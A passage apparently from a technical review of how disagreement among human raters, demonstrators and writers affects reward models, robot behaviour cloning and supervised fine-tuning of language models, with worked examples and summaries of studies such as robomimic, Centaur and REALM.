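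Wu's second experiment tested whether language models would do better as judges. Fifteen models compared replies and were then calmly told that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But some of the models that rarely accepted it seem to have been checking their own written reasoning. When the first answer contained only a choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but openly disagreed and urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Most of the fifteen are well behind the current best models, so these rates may be out of date.

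In the third experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in part of a large preference dataset, trained reward models on the result and tested them on unaltered labels. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance only when half the labels were swapped.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If raters prefer a to b with probability p, and a share s of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded rate becomes

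s + (1 − 2s)p

As long as the share of swapped labels, s, is below one half, most labels still favour the reply people prefer, so a model with enough data still ranks the two replies correctly. But the gap between their scores shrinks. When s is 0.3, a preference of 88% becomes about 65%, and the gap falls from 2 to about 0.6. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it barely changes. In Wu's data, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap for the smaller of two reward models, while the larger needed 33%.

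The loss matters when a developer uses the scores to choose among many replies. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies, then judged the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing from more replies shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The scores from the models trained on swapped labels still kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

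People change their answers most on close calls, so Wu also swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. The test probably exaggerates the danger, because raters who are torn between two replies might choose the "wrong" one half the time but wouldn't get every close pair backwards.

In practice, the test labels would contain errors as well. A developer who sees 65% accuracy then can't tell whether the model is poor or the raters are inconsistent, unless the data include enough repeated judgements to estimate the highest accuracy a model could achieve on those labels.

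### What raters believe about the system

Raters' answers also depend on what they think the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in one video of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for mistakes. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing.

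People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well. The difference was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs affect preferences, but weak evidence about how much they affect a typical rater's preferences.

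Changing an answer in this way can be sensible. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a bad driver. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a similar problem using a system that made random moves at a fixed rate and artificial raters that assumed various rates. In three of the four conditions, training worked best when the raters assumed the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds. Otherwise, each rater will make different assumptions about what the system can do, perhaps based on the last chatbot they used.

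What raters believe the task is for can also affect their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Their answers then reflect what they think the system should learn, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves. Developers should decide which of the two they want and tell every rater the same thing.

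### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went further and tried to make people's answers fit the formula that the learning algorithm assumes. Their participants compared short paths in a game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People can judge a path by adding up the points it collects or by how good the driver's decisions were. By the second method, a path heading straight for the goal can beat one that stops for a coin. An algorithm that assumes the first method will misinterpret the answers of people who use the second.

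The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other. Displaying the relevant score beside each path worked for both methods, but a developer can't do this without already knowing what people value. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked for both, but the lesson carried over to a different game only for adding up points, perhaps because judging decisions by calculation was tiring. The third way was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards adding up points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The teaching and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

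Telling whether this improves the data or manufactures agreement requires a measure other than agreement. In the game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true points, so they could check whether a system trained on the answers played well. The interventions usually led to better play, but not always. People who had learned to add up points gave answers that fitted the formula more closely, but systems trained on those answers played well less often than systems trained on the control group's. If the researchers had measured only the fit, they would have counted this intervention as a success.

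Chatbot replies usually have no true score to check ratings against. The case for training raters is strongest in the first of Coyne's three roles, where raters stand in for the designers, because their job is to apply the designers' standard. The case is also sound when raters give evidence about facts, if training makes them more accurate on items with known answers. When raters are supposed to exercise authority on behalf of a community, teaching them how to judge a contested question partly decides it for them.

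The draft-comment example shows how agreement can rise while the results get worse. Suppose a developer tries to reduce inconsistent answers by training every rater to assume that all drafts are for work. The raters then choose blunt comments every time. They agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, so the dataset passes every repeat check. But blunt comments are worth 10 to the 60% of users with work drafts and 0 to the other 40%, an average of 6, while the mixed reply would have been worth 8 to everyone. Showing raters the purpose of each draft would have made them just as consistent without hiding what the other 40% wanted.

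## Behaviour cloning from people who act differently

Demonstrators disagree just as raters do, but their disagreement shows up in their movements. The loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, largely determines what a policy learns from that disagreement.

Suppose 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% pass it on the right, and the data record these choices as steering values of −1 and +1. If the policy must output a single value a, its average squared error is

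0.6(a + 1)² + 0.4(a − 1)² = a² + 0.4a + 1

The error is smallest at a = −0.2, so the car steers almost straight ahead and hits the obstacle, and longer training makes it do so more reliably. Steering at −0.2 has an error of 0.96, compared with 1.6 for passing on the left and 2.4 for passing on the right.

A policy trained to minimise absolute error learns the median action, which here is −1, so it always passes on the left. But for a robot arm with several joints, the median positions of the individual joints can combine into a movement that nobody made. A policy that models the whole distribution of actions can instead learn to pass on each side as often as the drivers did, as language models learn the distribution of the next token.

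### Policies that can keep both routes

Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, so a policy can't simply list a probability for every action. Engineers have several ways around this.

A mixture policy outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. For the obstacle, it could place a curve with weight 0.6 at −1 and another with weight 0.4 at +1, then pick one at random and steer accordingly. The engineer must choose the number of curves in advance.

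A latent-variable policy has an extra input, a short code for whatever the observation doesn't determine. During training, one network receives the demonstrator's action and produces the code, which might come to mean "left" or "right". Another network uses the code and the observation to reproduce the action. When the robot is working, there is no demonstrator's action to encode, so the policy draws a code at random. Training therefore penalizes codes that look unlike random draws, but this penalty can erase the information they carry. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* proves that reliably telling K equally common actions apart takes at least log₂ K bits, or one bit for two routes, and that the information in the code can't exceed a constant divided by the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no useful information and the policy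 goes back to averaging. According to this analysis, the default setting of ACT, a widely used method, is likely to have this effect.

Diffusion policies, and the closely related flow policies, start from random numbers and turn them into an action through a series of small corrections. Some starting points lead to the left route and others to the right. Near the border between these two groups, almost identical starting points have to end far apart. If the network's output changes too gradually there, some starting points lead into the obstacle. In the same paper's simulated navigation tasks, a flow policy succeeded in at least 99% of trials on two tasks where its output changed sharply between routes. On two harder tasks with sixteen routes, its output changed more gradually and success fell to 47% and 41%, although it had learned nearly all of the routes.

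These corrections also take time. Rana, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *IMLE Policy* that a diffusion policy with 100 corrections could plan only 1.8 times a second. A flow policy with a single step could plan 110 times a second, but it averaged the two routes when pushing a block that demonstrators had approached from either side.

A simpler design proposes several actions and picks one. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, taught a humanoid robot to load a plate into a dishwasher using a network that proposes five movements and predicts the error of each. Training corrects only the proposal closest to what the demonstrator did, so the proposals can specialize. The robot inserted the plate in 7 of 10 trials when it used the proposal with the lowest predicted error, in 3 when it picked one at random, and in none when it averaged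 all five.

This shows that averaging can be harmful, but not that differences between people caused the harm. The proposals had specialized in different stages of the task, such as reaching and grasping, so averaging them mixed movements from different stages. Ordinary cloning, which outputs a single movement, succeeded in 5 of 10 trials. With so few trials, that is not clearly worse than 7.

### Why demonstrators differ

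Whether a policy should keep both routes depends on why the drivers chose differently.

| Source of variation | Example | What the policy should do |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Both routes are safe and lead to the same place | Take either route and stick to it |
| Skill | Some drivers clip the obstacle | Learn less from the bad driving, or correct it |
| Goal | The left route leads to the station and the right one to the airport | Find out where the passenger wants to go |
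| Hidden context | Drivers saw oncoming traffic that the camera missed | Get a better view, or slow down and ask for help |

Copying the drivers' proportions works well for differences in style but badly for differences in goals. If 60% of passengers want the station, 40% want one other place, and the policy picks destinations at random in the same proportions, it will take 52% of passengers to the right place (0.6² + 0.4²). Always driving to the station would get 60% to the right place, and asking passengers where they want to go would get nearly all of them there.

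Hidden context causes the same problem. If the drivers were avoiding traffic that isn't in the policy's inputs, copying their proportions will make the policy choose the blocked side 48% of the time.

As with the 73% split among raters, the recordings may look identical in all four cases, so a developer can't tell from the 60% figure alone whether to keep both routes, discard one or install another camera.

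### One skilled operator or six of mixed skill

An early study of how mixed demonstrators affect cloning produced the robomimic datasets, which researchers still use. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected 200 demonstrations of each task from one experienced operator. They also collected 300 from a group of six, made up of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. They then trained policies on each set, some of which saw only the current observation while others also had a memory of recent steps. These are the success rates in simulation when the policies received the exact positions of objects:

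| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a can in a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut onto a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The group's data never gave better results, although it contained 50% more demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues think this was probably because the six operators included weaker ones and used different strategies. The experiment can't separate these two causes. The figures are also optimistic, because they come from the best version of each policy during training.

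Memory probably helps by recovering some of the hidden context, such as what the operator has just done, and it may also help a policy keep to the style it started in. But on the hardest task, hanging a wrench on a frame, memory lowered success from 29% to 19% when the policy received exact positions, while raising it from 20% to 67% when the policy received camera images.

The researchers also tested adding demonstrations from weaker operators to those from skilled ones. On the nut task, a policy without memory succeeded 59% of the time after training on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators. Adding 100 from the two worst lowered this to 47%. For a policy with memory, the same addition raised success from 66% to 73%. Poor demonstrations can therefore help, but less than good ones do, since training on 200 from the single experienced operator gave 84% success.

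In another dataset, one operator handled each of 100 starting positions twice, once putting the can in the bin and once deliberately throwing it outside. After training on this data, the policy with memory put the can in the bin 70% of the time. The recorded movements don't show which outcome the operator wanted, so a method that only copies actions has no basis for favouring the bin.

### Correcting mistakes and finding the skilled demonstrators

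If the demonstrators share a goal and differ mainly in skill, a developer can try to recover what they meant to do. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) treats each recorded action as the centre of a circle of actions the person might have intended. Its method, Counter-BC, lets the policy choose any action within the circle and trains it to be confident in that choice. Because networks tend to produce similar outputs in similar situations, the policy smooths out small, inconsistent errors.

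Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 people, who drove simulated cars, balanced a pole and used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. On the real air-hockey table, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with three other cloning methods. On robomimic's can task, with data from all six operators, Counter-BC had a success rate 21% higher in relative terms than ordinary cloning. When simulated demonstrators made no mistakes, all the methods did about equally well, as expected if the benefit comes from removing errors.

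The engineer has to set the radius of the circle, and a bad choice can make the policy worse than ordinary cloning. In the obstacle example, a radius of 1 would put driving straight ahead within the circles around both −1 and +1, so the method could infer that everyone had meant to hit the obstacle. At the recommended radius of 0.2 to 0.5, the circles don't overlap. Sagheb and Losey expect the policy would then probably settle on one side, which is fine if the drivers differed only in style. If the drivers had different goals, the policy would probably learn only one of them, so Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting the demonstrations by goal first.

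A developer can also try to work out which demonstrators are skilled. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, do this by training a classifier to predict who produced each action. Suppose two drivers record the same number of actions, and 90% of one driver's are good but only 10% of the other's are. Then 90% of the good actions come from the better driver, and 90% of the bad ones come from the worse driver. The classifier's predictions therefore separate good actions from bad ones without anyone labelling them. An expert still has to identify which group is the good one, but can usually do so by checking a single action. The system then uses its estimates as a reward while the robot practises.

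In one test, good actions made up between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's data. A simulated four-legged robot trained with this method scored about 6,100 points, compared with 1,300 for ordinary cloning and 1,700 for the best rival method that also practised on the unsorted data. When all the demonstrators were poor, with 5–15% good actions, the robot still scored about 5,900. But the first estimates of skill were much less accurate, because the classifier had only small differences between demonstrators to learn from.

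The researchers simulated these six demonstrators by mixing actions from the same good policy and the same bad policy in different proportions, so they differed only in skill. Real drivers also differ in style. If the most skilled driver always passed on the left, the classifier could wrongly treat that as a sign of skill.

### Does a robot need to learn more than one route?

Diffusion and flow policies became popular in robotics partly because they can learn several ways of doing the same task. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability is not why these policies perform well. They trained flow policies and squared-error policies with the same network designs on 28 common benchmarks. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision.

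The researchers then checked whether the flow policies had learned separate routes. They sampled many actions at points where a demonstrator could reasonably have taken either route, and found a single cluster each time. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97% to 95% at pushing a block, and from 80% to 76% at hanging a tool. In the obstacle example, averaging would have caused a crash every time.

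They also used added noise to train a policy that predicts one action and refines it once. It doesn't try to learn a distribution, but it roughly matched the flow policies. On the hardest group of tasks in one benchmark, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the flow policy and 78.0% for a policy that predicts the action in one step. Much of the flow policy's advantage therefore seems to come from refining the action in stages.

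Squared-error policies can avoid the obstacle because two demonstrations rarely contain exactly the same observation. One car may approach slightly further to the left than another, and a flexible network can learn to go left from one position and right from the other. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the chores in different orders, deterministic policies produced about as much variety as the flow policies.

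One result is less clear than the paper's conclusion. To remove disagreement from the tool-hanging data, the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. The flow policies still did better, by 72% to 64%, but their lead was 8 points, down from 20 with human data (78% to 58%). This suggests that human variation may have accounted for part of the advantage, although the new demonstrations could have differed in other ways.

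The simulated benchmarks also contain little disagreement. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* estimates how many distinct actions demonstrators took in similar situations, and finds averages of only 1.0 to 1.2 in five common simulated benchmarks. In a surgical robot task with two ways to grasp tissue, the estimate was 2.3 for longer movements. The squared-error policy averaged the two grasps and failed every time, while a policy that had learned only one grasp succeeded in 85% of trials.

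The two papers are therefore compatible. Averaging is a serious problem when the data contain real conflicts, but the usual benchmarks contain few, and a robot needs only one good route to complete a task. It is still unclear how common such conflicts are in large collections from many operators, such as the shirt-folding recordings. Learning one route is not enough for a system that has to predict people. For example, a traffic simulator in which every driver passed on the left would mispredict 40% of them.

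### Copying one person at a time

If each person acts consistently, a developer can avoid blending people together by training a separate model for each person. The best-known evidence that this can work comes from chess, where websites store thousands of games by the same players. Maia is a chess program that predicts the move a human would make, rather than the best move. Its developers first trained each version on games by players of similar strength. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues then trained it further on individual players' games. The personal models predicted their own player's moves better than the general model did, and could help identify who had played a set of games. In related work, the team identified the right player from thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy, using 100 games.

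These players' habits, probably including their favourite openings and typical mistakes, were evidently stable enough to copy. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because the board shows almost everything that matters, both players want to win, and the most active players have produced far more data than most robot operators will. For example, each of robomimic's six operators gave only 50 demonstrations per task.

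### Signs of trouble

A policy can predict demonstrators' actions accurately and still fail at the task. In *Much Ado About Noising*, squared-error and flow policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations (those not used in training), even on tasks where their success rates differed. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than that of the best version. One reason is that small errors take a robot into situations that no demonstrator recorded, where the policy's accuracy on the recordings is a poor predictor of how well it will act. Another is that the action with the lowest squared error can itself be a failure, as in the obstacle example, where it hits the obstacle. Developers therefore need to run full trials, and enough of them to distinguish a 70% success rate from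 a 50% one.

Hesitation is another warning sign. A policy that has learned both routes may start left, then replan and turn right. If it chose a side five times independently, with the same 60/40 split as the drivers, it would pick the same side every time in only 9% of attempts (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). The actual risk of switching is usually smaller, because a car that has moved far enough left reaches positions from which every demonstrator continued left.

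Rana and colleagues reduce hesitation by generating several plans and choosing the one closest to the unfinished part of the previous plan. From time to time they choose one at random instead, so that the robot doesn't keep following a bad plan. In simulation, this raised average success on the tool-hanging task from 52% to 69%, but lowered it from 77% to 73% on a task with two blocks. Before adding such a rule, a developer can sample many plans from the same observation and see whether they form separate groups. If the average of these plans does much worse than a single sampled plan, the policy has probably learned separate routes that don't work when averaged.

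Results may get worse as more people contribute demonstrations. To find out why, a developer can train one policy with extra demonstrations from the original operators and another with the same number from new people. If only the new people's data lower the success rate, the cause is a difference between the people, not the amount of data. The developer can then train a policy on the new people's demonstrations alone. If it also does badly, the new people are probably less skilled, but if it does well, their way of doing the task probably conflicts with the original operators' way.

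## Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by different people

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so when writers disagree, SFT teaches it how common each kind of answer is. The user then receives one answer sampled from that mixture. By contrast, a robot that averages two steering angles may drive into an obstacle that either angle alone would avoid.

### How a model mixes writers

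Suppose 60% of the example answers to a prompt are blunt and 40% are gentle, and that both kinds of writer like to open with "Thanks for sharing this." The opening gives no clue about what comes next. Half of the blunt writers then continue with "However", but only a tenth of the gentle ones do. Once "However" is on the page, the chance that this is a blunt answer is

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 88%

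and a well-fitted model will continue bluntly about that often. The earlier formula for hidden context, z, still applies, with the reply so far, y, added to the prompt, x:

P(next | x, y) = Σ_z P(z | x, y) · P(next | x, y, z)

As the reply grows, it usually fits one kind of writer better and better, so the model's predictions come to depend mostly on how that kind of writer would continue. Its output therefore varies more between replies than within them. A reply can still change course if the different kinds of writers sounded alike up to that point. For example, if everyone summarizes a draft in the same neutral way before giving a verdict, the model's summary doesn't indicate which verdict will follow.

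The prompt provides evidence in the same way. If "Dear hiring committee" appears in 30% of work drafts and 1% of personal ones, a draft containing it has about a 98% chance of being for work. But training picks up any clue that helps prediction, including clues unrelated to what the user wants. If one terse writer answered most of the cooking prompts, the model will learn to give everyone terse answers about cooking.

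The settings for generating text also affect which kind of answer the model gives. Many developers lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or always take the most likely token. This may not produce the most common kind of answer. Suppose 60% of writers are blunt and split evenly between three opening words, while the 40% who are gentle all start with "Lovely". "Lovely" is then the most likely first word, because each blunt opening appears in only 20% of answers. A model that always takes the most likely token will therefore always give the gentle reply, even though most writers were blunt.

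### What the mixture is worth to users

In the draft-comment example, suppose each demonstrator comments on a draft of their own and writes the reply that best suits that draft. People with work drafts write blunt replies, and people with personal writing write gentle ones. The model's input doesn't include the draft's purpose, so it learns to be blunt 60% of the time. Like the car that picked destinations at random, it suits the user only 52% of the time, for an average value of 5.2. Always giving the most common reply would average 6. The mixed reply would average 8, but nobody wrote it, so a model that fits the data perfectly never produces it.

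More examples of the same kind won't help, but the developer could hide the purpose from the demonstrators. Someone who doesn't know whether a draft is a job application or a poem has good reason to write the mixed reply. If the developer tells demonstrators the purpose, the model should receive it too.

### Centaur and the choices of 60,000 people

Most SFT datasets contain only one or two answers to each prompt, so it is hard to check whether a model has learned the right mixture of answers. Psychology experiments make this easier because many people face the same task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on text versions of 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and over 10 million choices. They called the result Centaur and computed the loss only on the participants' responses.

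The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. Before each choice, the model saw the instructions and everything the person had done so far. Its average score corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama before fine-tuning and 57% for models psychologists had designed for the tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

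That comparison favours Centaur somewhat. Binz and colleagues gave each psychological model the same settings for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur can adjust to the individual during the session because its prompt includes that person's earlier choices.

Centaur also reproduced some of the variation between people. In one task, players choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a different planet, and look for treasure where they land. When a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the player finds treasure, some players pick the same ship again, while others switch to the ship that usually goes there. When Centaur played by itself, some runs followed the first strategy, some followed the second and some combined them, as people do. The mixture account predicts this variation between runs.

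But predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Consider a person who nearly always repeats their last choice and occasionally switches for a good reason. The rule "same as last time" predicts most of their choices, but left to itself it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, looked for this kind of failure by feeding Centaur's own choices back into the prompt. In one game, the better of two options became the worse one after 50 turns. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted choices less well but adapted more realistically. (The standard of comparison in this game was a simple learning formula, not people.)

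The two teams disagree about Centaur's behaviour in a task where people have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People try the less familiar machine more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn in later ones. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to adjust its exploration to the number of choices left. Both results may be right, because a model can match people's average behaviour without responding to circumstances as they do. Testing whether the model adjusts matters more for an assistant that has to tell one situation from another.

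*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. On four tasks, Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. If Centaur relied on the instructions, it should then have done badly at predicting people who had followed the original ones, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of past answers, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers. It did best with the full original text, so it was using some of the content. These cues are also fair evidence for an imitator to use, because people do have habits such as repeating answers. But a new instruction could change a person's behaviour and leave the model's prediction much the same.

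Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Science (2025) reported complaints that it can recall too many digits and produce superhuman reaction times. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction is not explanation, and Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A developer who only wants a good imitator does not need an explanation, but still has a practical problem if the model behaves implausibly when a task is changed in simple ways.

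Centaur's data can't show whether a person's habits carry over from one task to another, because the dataset doesn't link a person's answers across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recruited about 600 Americans, each of whom did about half of the 12 tasks in a new dataset. They then trained a model to predict someone's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. For tasks involving risk or delay, the model's score corresponds to assigning the actual choices a probability of about 45% when it had the person's own behaviour, 42% when it had somebody else's and 41% when it had nobody's. People's habits therefore carry over, but knowing them improves the predictions only modestly. The median participant finished in 36 minutes, so the result provides little evidence about whether the habits would last until the following week.

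### Does fine-tuning narrow the range of answers?

SFT often loses part of the mixture that it preserves in theory. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several models and benchmarks that models give a narrower range of answers after SFT. They attribute this both to training, which gives too little weight to patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and to the model forgetting some of what it knew before. Asano and colleagues also found some narrowing in a game with two slot machines, where their model's predictions of how many points people would lose through poor choices varied less than the real losses.

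The theory fails partly because it assumes the same prompt appears many times with different answers. If a prompt appears once, with one answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. Only the influence of similar prompts keeps the probability below that, and this influence weakens with repeated passes through the data. Binz and colleagues stopped after a single pass because longer training led to overfitting.

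Some researchers have changed the loss to keep more variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a "tempered focal" loss, which they report makes answers more varied while keeping their quality high. Focal losses give less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, so rare tokens count for more. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages variety selectively, depending on how much room there is for alternatives at each token. It is meant to prepare models for a later stage of trial-and-error training, which works poorly if the model keeps trying the same solution. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average score after that stage by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

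More varied answers can still appear in the wrong proportions. A standard focal loss multiplies the usual loss on each token by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave that token. If 60% of the answers in the data are blunt and 40% are gentle, a model that minimizes this loss will give blunt answers about 54% of the time. Mathematics benchmarks can't reveal this error, because any correct solution counts. A developer can detect it by having many people write new answers to a small set of prompts, sampling the same number from the model, and comparing how often each kind of answer appears.

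Narrowing can also raise the average value of replies. In the draft-comment example, the average rises from 5.2 to 6 when a model drifts from 60% blunt replies to 100%. But people who share personal writing, who used to get a suitable reply 40% of the time, now never get one.

### Learning whose labels to trust

If writers differ because some are careless, keeping their mistakes in the mixture serves nobody. A method called REALM estimates how reliable each rater is during fine-tuning, using only a record of who gave which label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as coming either from the model's own prediction or from a random guess. For rater i and a question with K possible labels, the probability of label y is

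βᵢ · P(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where P(y) is the model's prediction and βᵢ is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together. If every β is 1, this is ordinary SFT.

Suppose there are two labels, and the model assigns a probability of only 10% to the one a rater chose. If the rater's β is 1, the label pulls hard on the model. If β is 0.2, the formula gives the label a probability of 42%, mostly because a guesser would choose it half the time, and the pull is about 21 times weaker than when β is 1. The method can work without an answer key because careful raters' labels depend on the text in ways a model can learn, while random labels don't.

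Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that thousands of people had labelled as personal attacks or not. They kept the 150 raters who agreed least with the accepted answers and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, a small model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary SFT. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for training on the majority vote and 91.6% for an older method that estimates raters' error rates before training begins. REALM also did best in every test on two other datasets with raters of very uneven quality. It made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions, where trained raters were about equally good. The gain for an ordinary pool of raters is probably between these results, since few developers would deliberately hire so many of the worst raters.

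REALM needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't handle free-form answers, and it treats disagreement as error. Suppose the only labels in the draft-comment example are "blunt" and "gentle", and each writer always gives the same one. REALM could treat every writer as reliable and predict a 60/40 split, for an average loss of 0.67. It could also treat "blunt" as correct and the gentle writers as guessing, for an average loss of 0.28. Training will favor the second option because its loss is lower, so REALM will classify 40% of the writers as unreliable even though all of them were right about their own drafts.

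### Training on both sides of a conflict

When both answers are legitimate, a developer can distinguish them by stating in the prompt which preference each one serves. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, do this with preference-paired fine-tuning, which trains one model on opposite answers to the same question. For example, an investment scenario has one answer for a risk-taker and another for someone cautious. Each training step adds the losses on the two answers, so every update to the model takes both into account.

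They built a dataset of 4,652 scenarios with four such conflicts: risk-taking against caution, competition against collaboration, immediate against delayed rewards, and intuition against analysis. They then asked models to pick the option that fitted a stated preference. These are the results for a small model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy on one side | Accuracy on the opposite side |
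|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% |
| SFT on the first side only | 85% | 35% |
| SFT on both sides | 85% | 74% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 88% | 82% |

Most of the improvement on the neglected side comes from including its answers in the training data. How much the paired training step adds depends on the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT on both sides averaged 60%, which is worse than no training, while paired fine-tuning averaged 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods were close (87% and 89%), and on a second dataset they tied at 96.67%, which Wang and colleagues give as their headline result.

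GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the scenarios and the options. People who checked a sample agreed with over 98% of the preference labels, so the categories are clear, but real people's conflicting preferences are rarely this clear. The experiment shows that one model can learn conflicting preferences when the prompt specifies which one applies. When the model is in use, Wang and colleagues infer the preference from three of the user's past choices. That inference will be wrong for someone who was cautious on those three occasions but feels bold today.

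### Learning one rater's way of explaining

A developer can also train on each person's answers separately, as the Maia team did with chess players. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting personal habits in two datasets where the same four raters judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgement. In one dataset, the raters said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

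The researchers trained a program to identify which rater wrote an explanation. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the part that reflected the sentences under discussion. The program named the right rater about 57% of the time from one explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when the researchers averaged 50 explanations by the same person. Averaging helps because the topics vary between explanations and largely cancel out, while the person's habits remain. For instance, one rater wrote longer explanations, and another used more first-person phrases and more words like "might".

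These habits carried over to sentence pairs that the program hadn't seen in training. That is good evidence that people answer in a consistent style, but it doesn't show that they would give the same judgement twice. Nobody judged the same pair again weeks later, and a person can explain in the same careful style why one sentence follows from another and, days later, why it doesn't. As with averages over many political questions, the stability is in the whole set of answers more than in any one of them.

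Chen and colleagues then trained models to imitate each rater. A 4-billion-parameter model matched a rater's label 55% of the time when shown 50 of that rater's past answers and a written profile. SFT on that rater's answers alone raised this to 64%. A further step trained the model to prefer the rater's own explanation to another rater's explanation of the same label. This made groups of explanations slightly easier to recognize as that rater's, but label accuracy stayed about the same, at 63%. Individual explanations remained hard to attribute. Another language model, asked which of the four raters' answers an output most resembled, picked the intended rater only 33% of the time.

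A shared model given only a rater's ID with each item separated the raters much less well than four separate sets of added parameters did. Adding names to a dataset may therefore not be enough to preserve individual styles. Training separate parameters for each person takes hundreds of examples from that person, and the storage grows with every new rater. Each dataset had only four raters, so it is also unclear whether people would be as easy to tell apart in a pool of a thousand.

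### Choosing what to do with the differences

A developer has to decide which differences the model should keep. In the draft-comment example, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | What it requires | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mixture | Nothing extra | 5.2 |
| Make the commonest reply the house style | Removing or rewriting the other replies | 6 |
| Write guidelines for when the purpose is unknown | Training the writers to give the mixed reply | 8 |
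| Tag each draft with its purpose | The purpose, both in training and in use | 10 |

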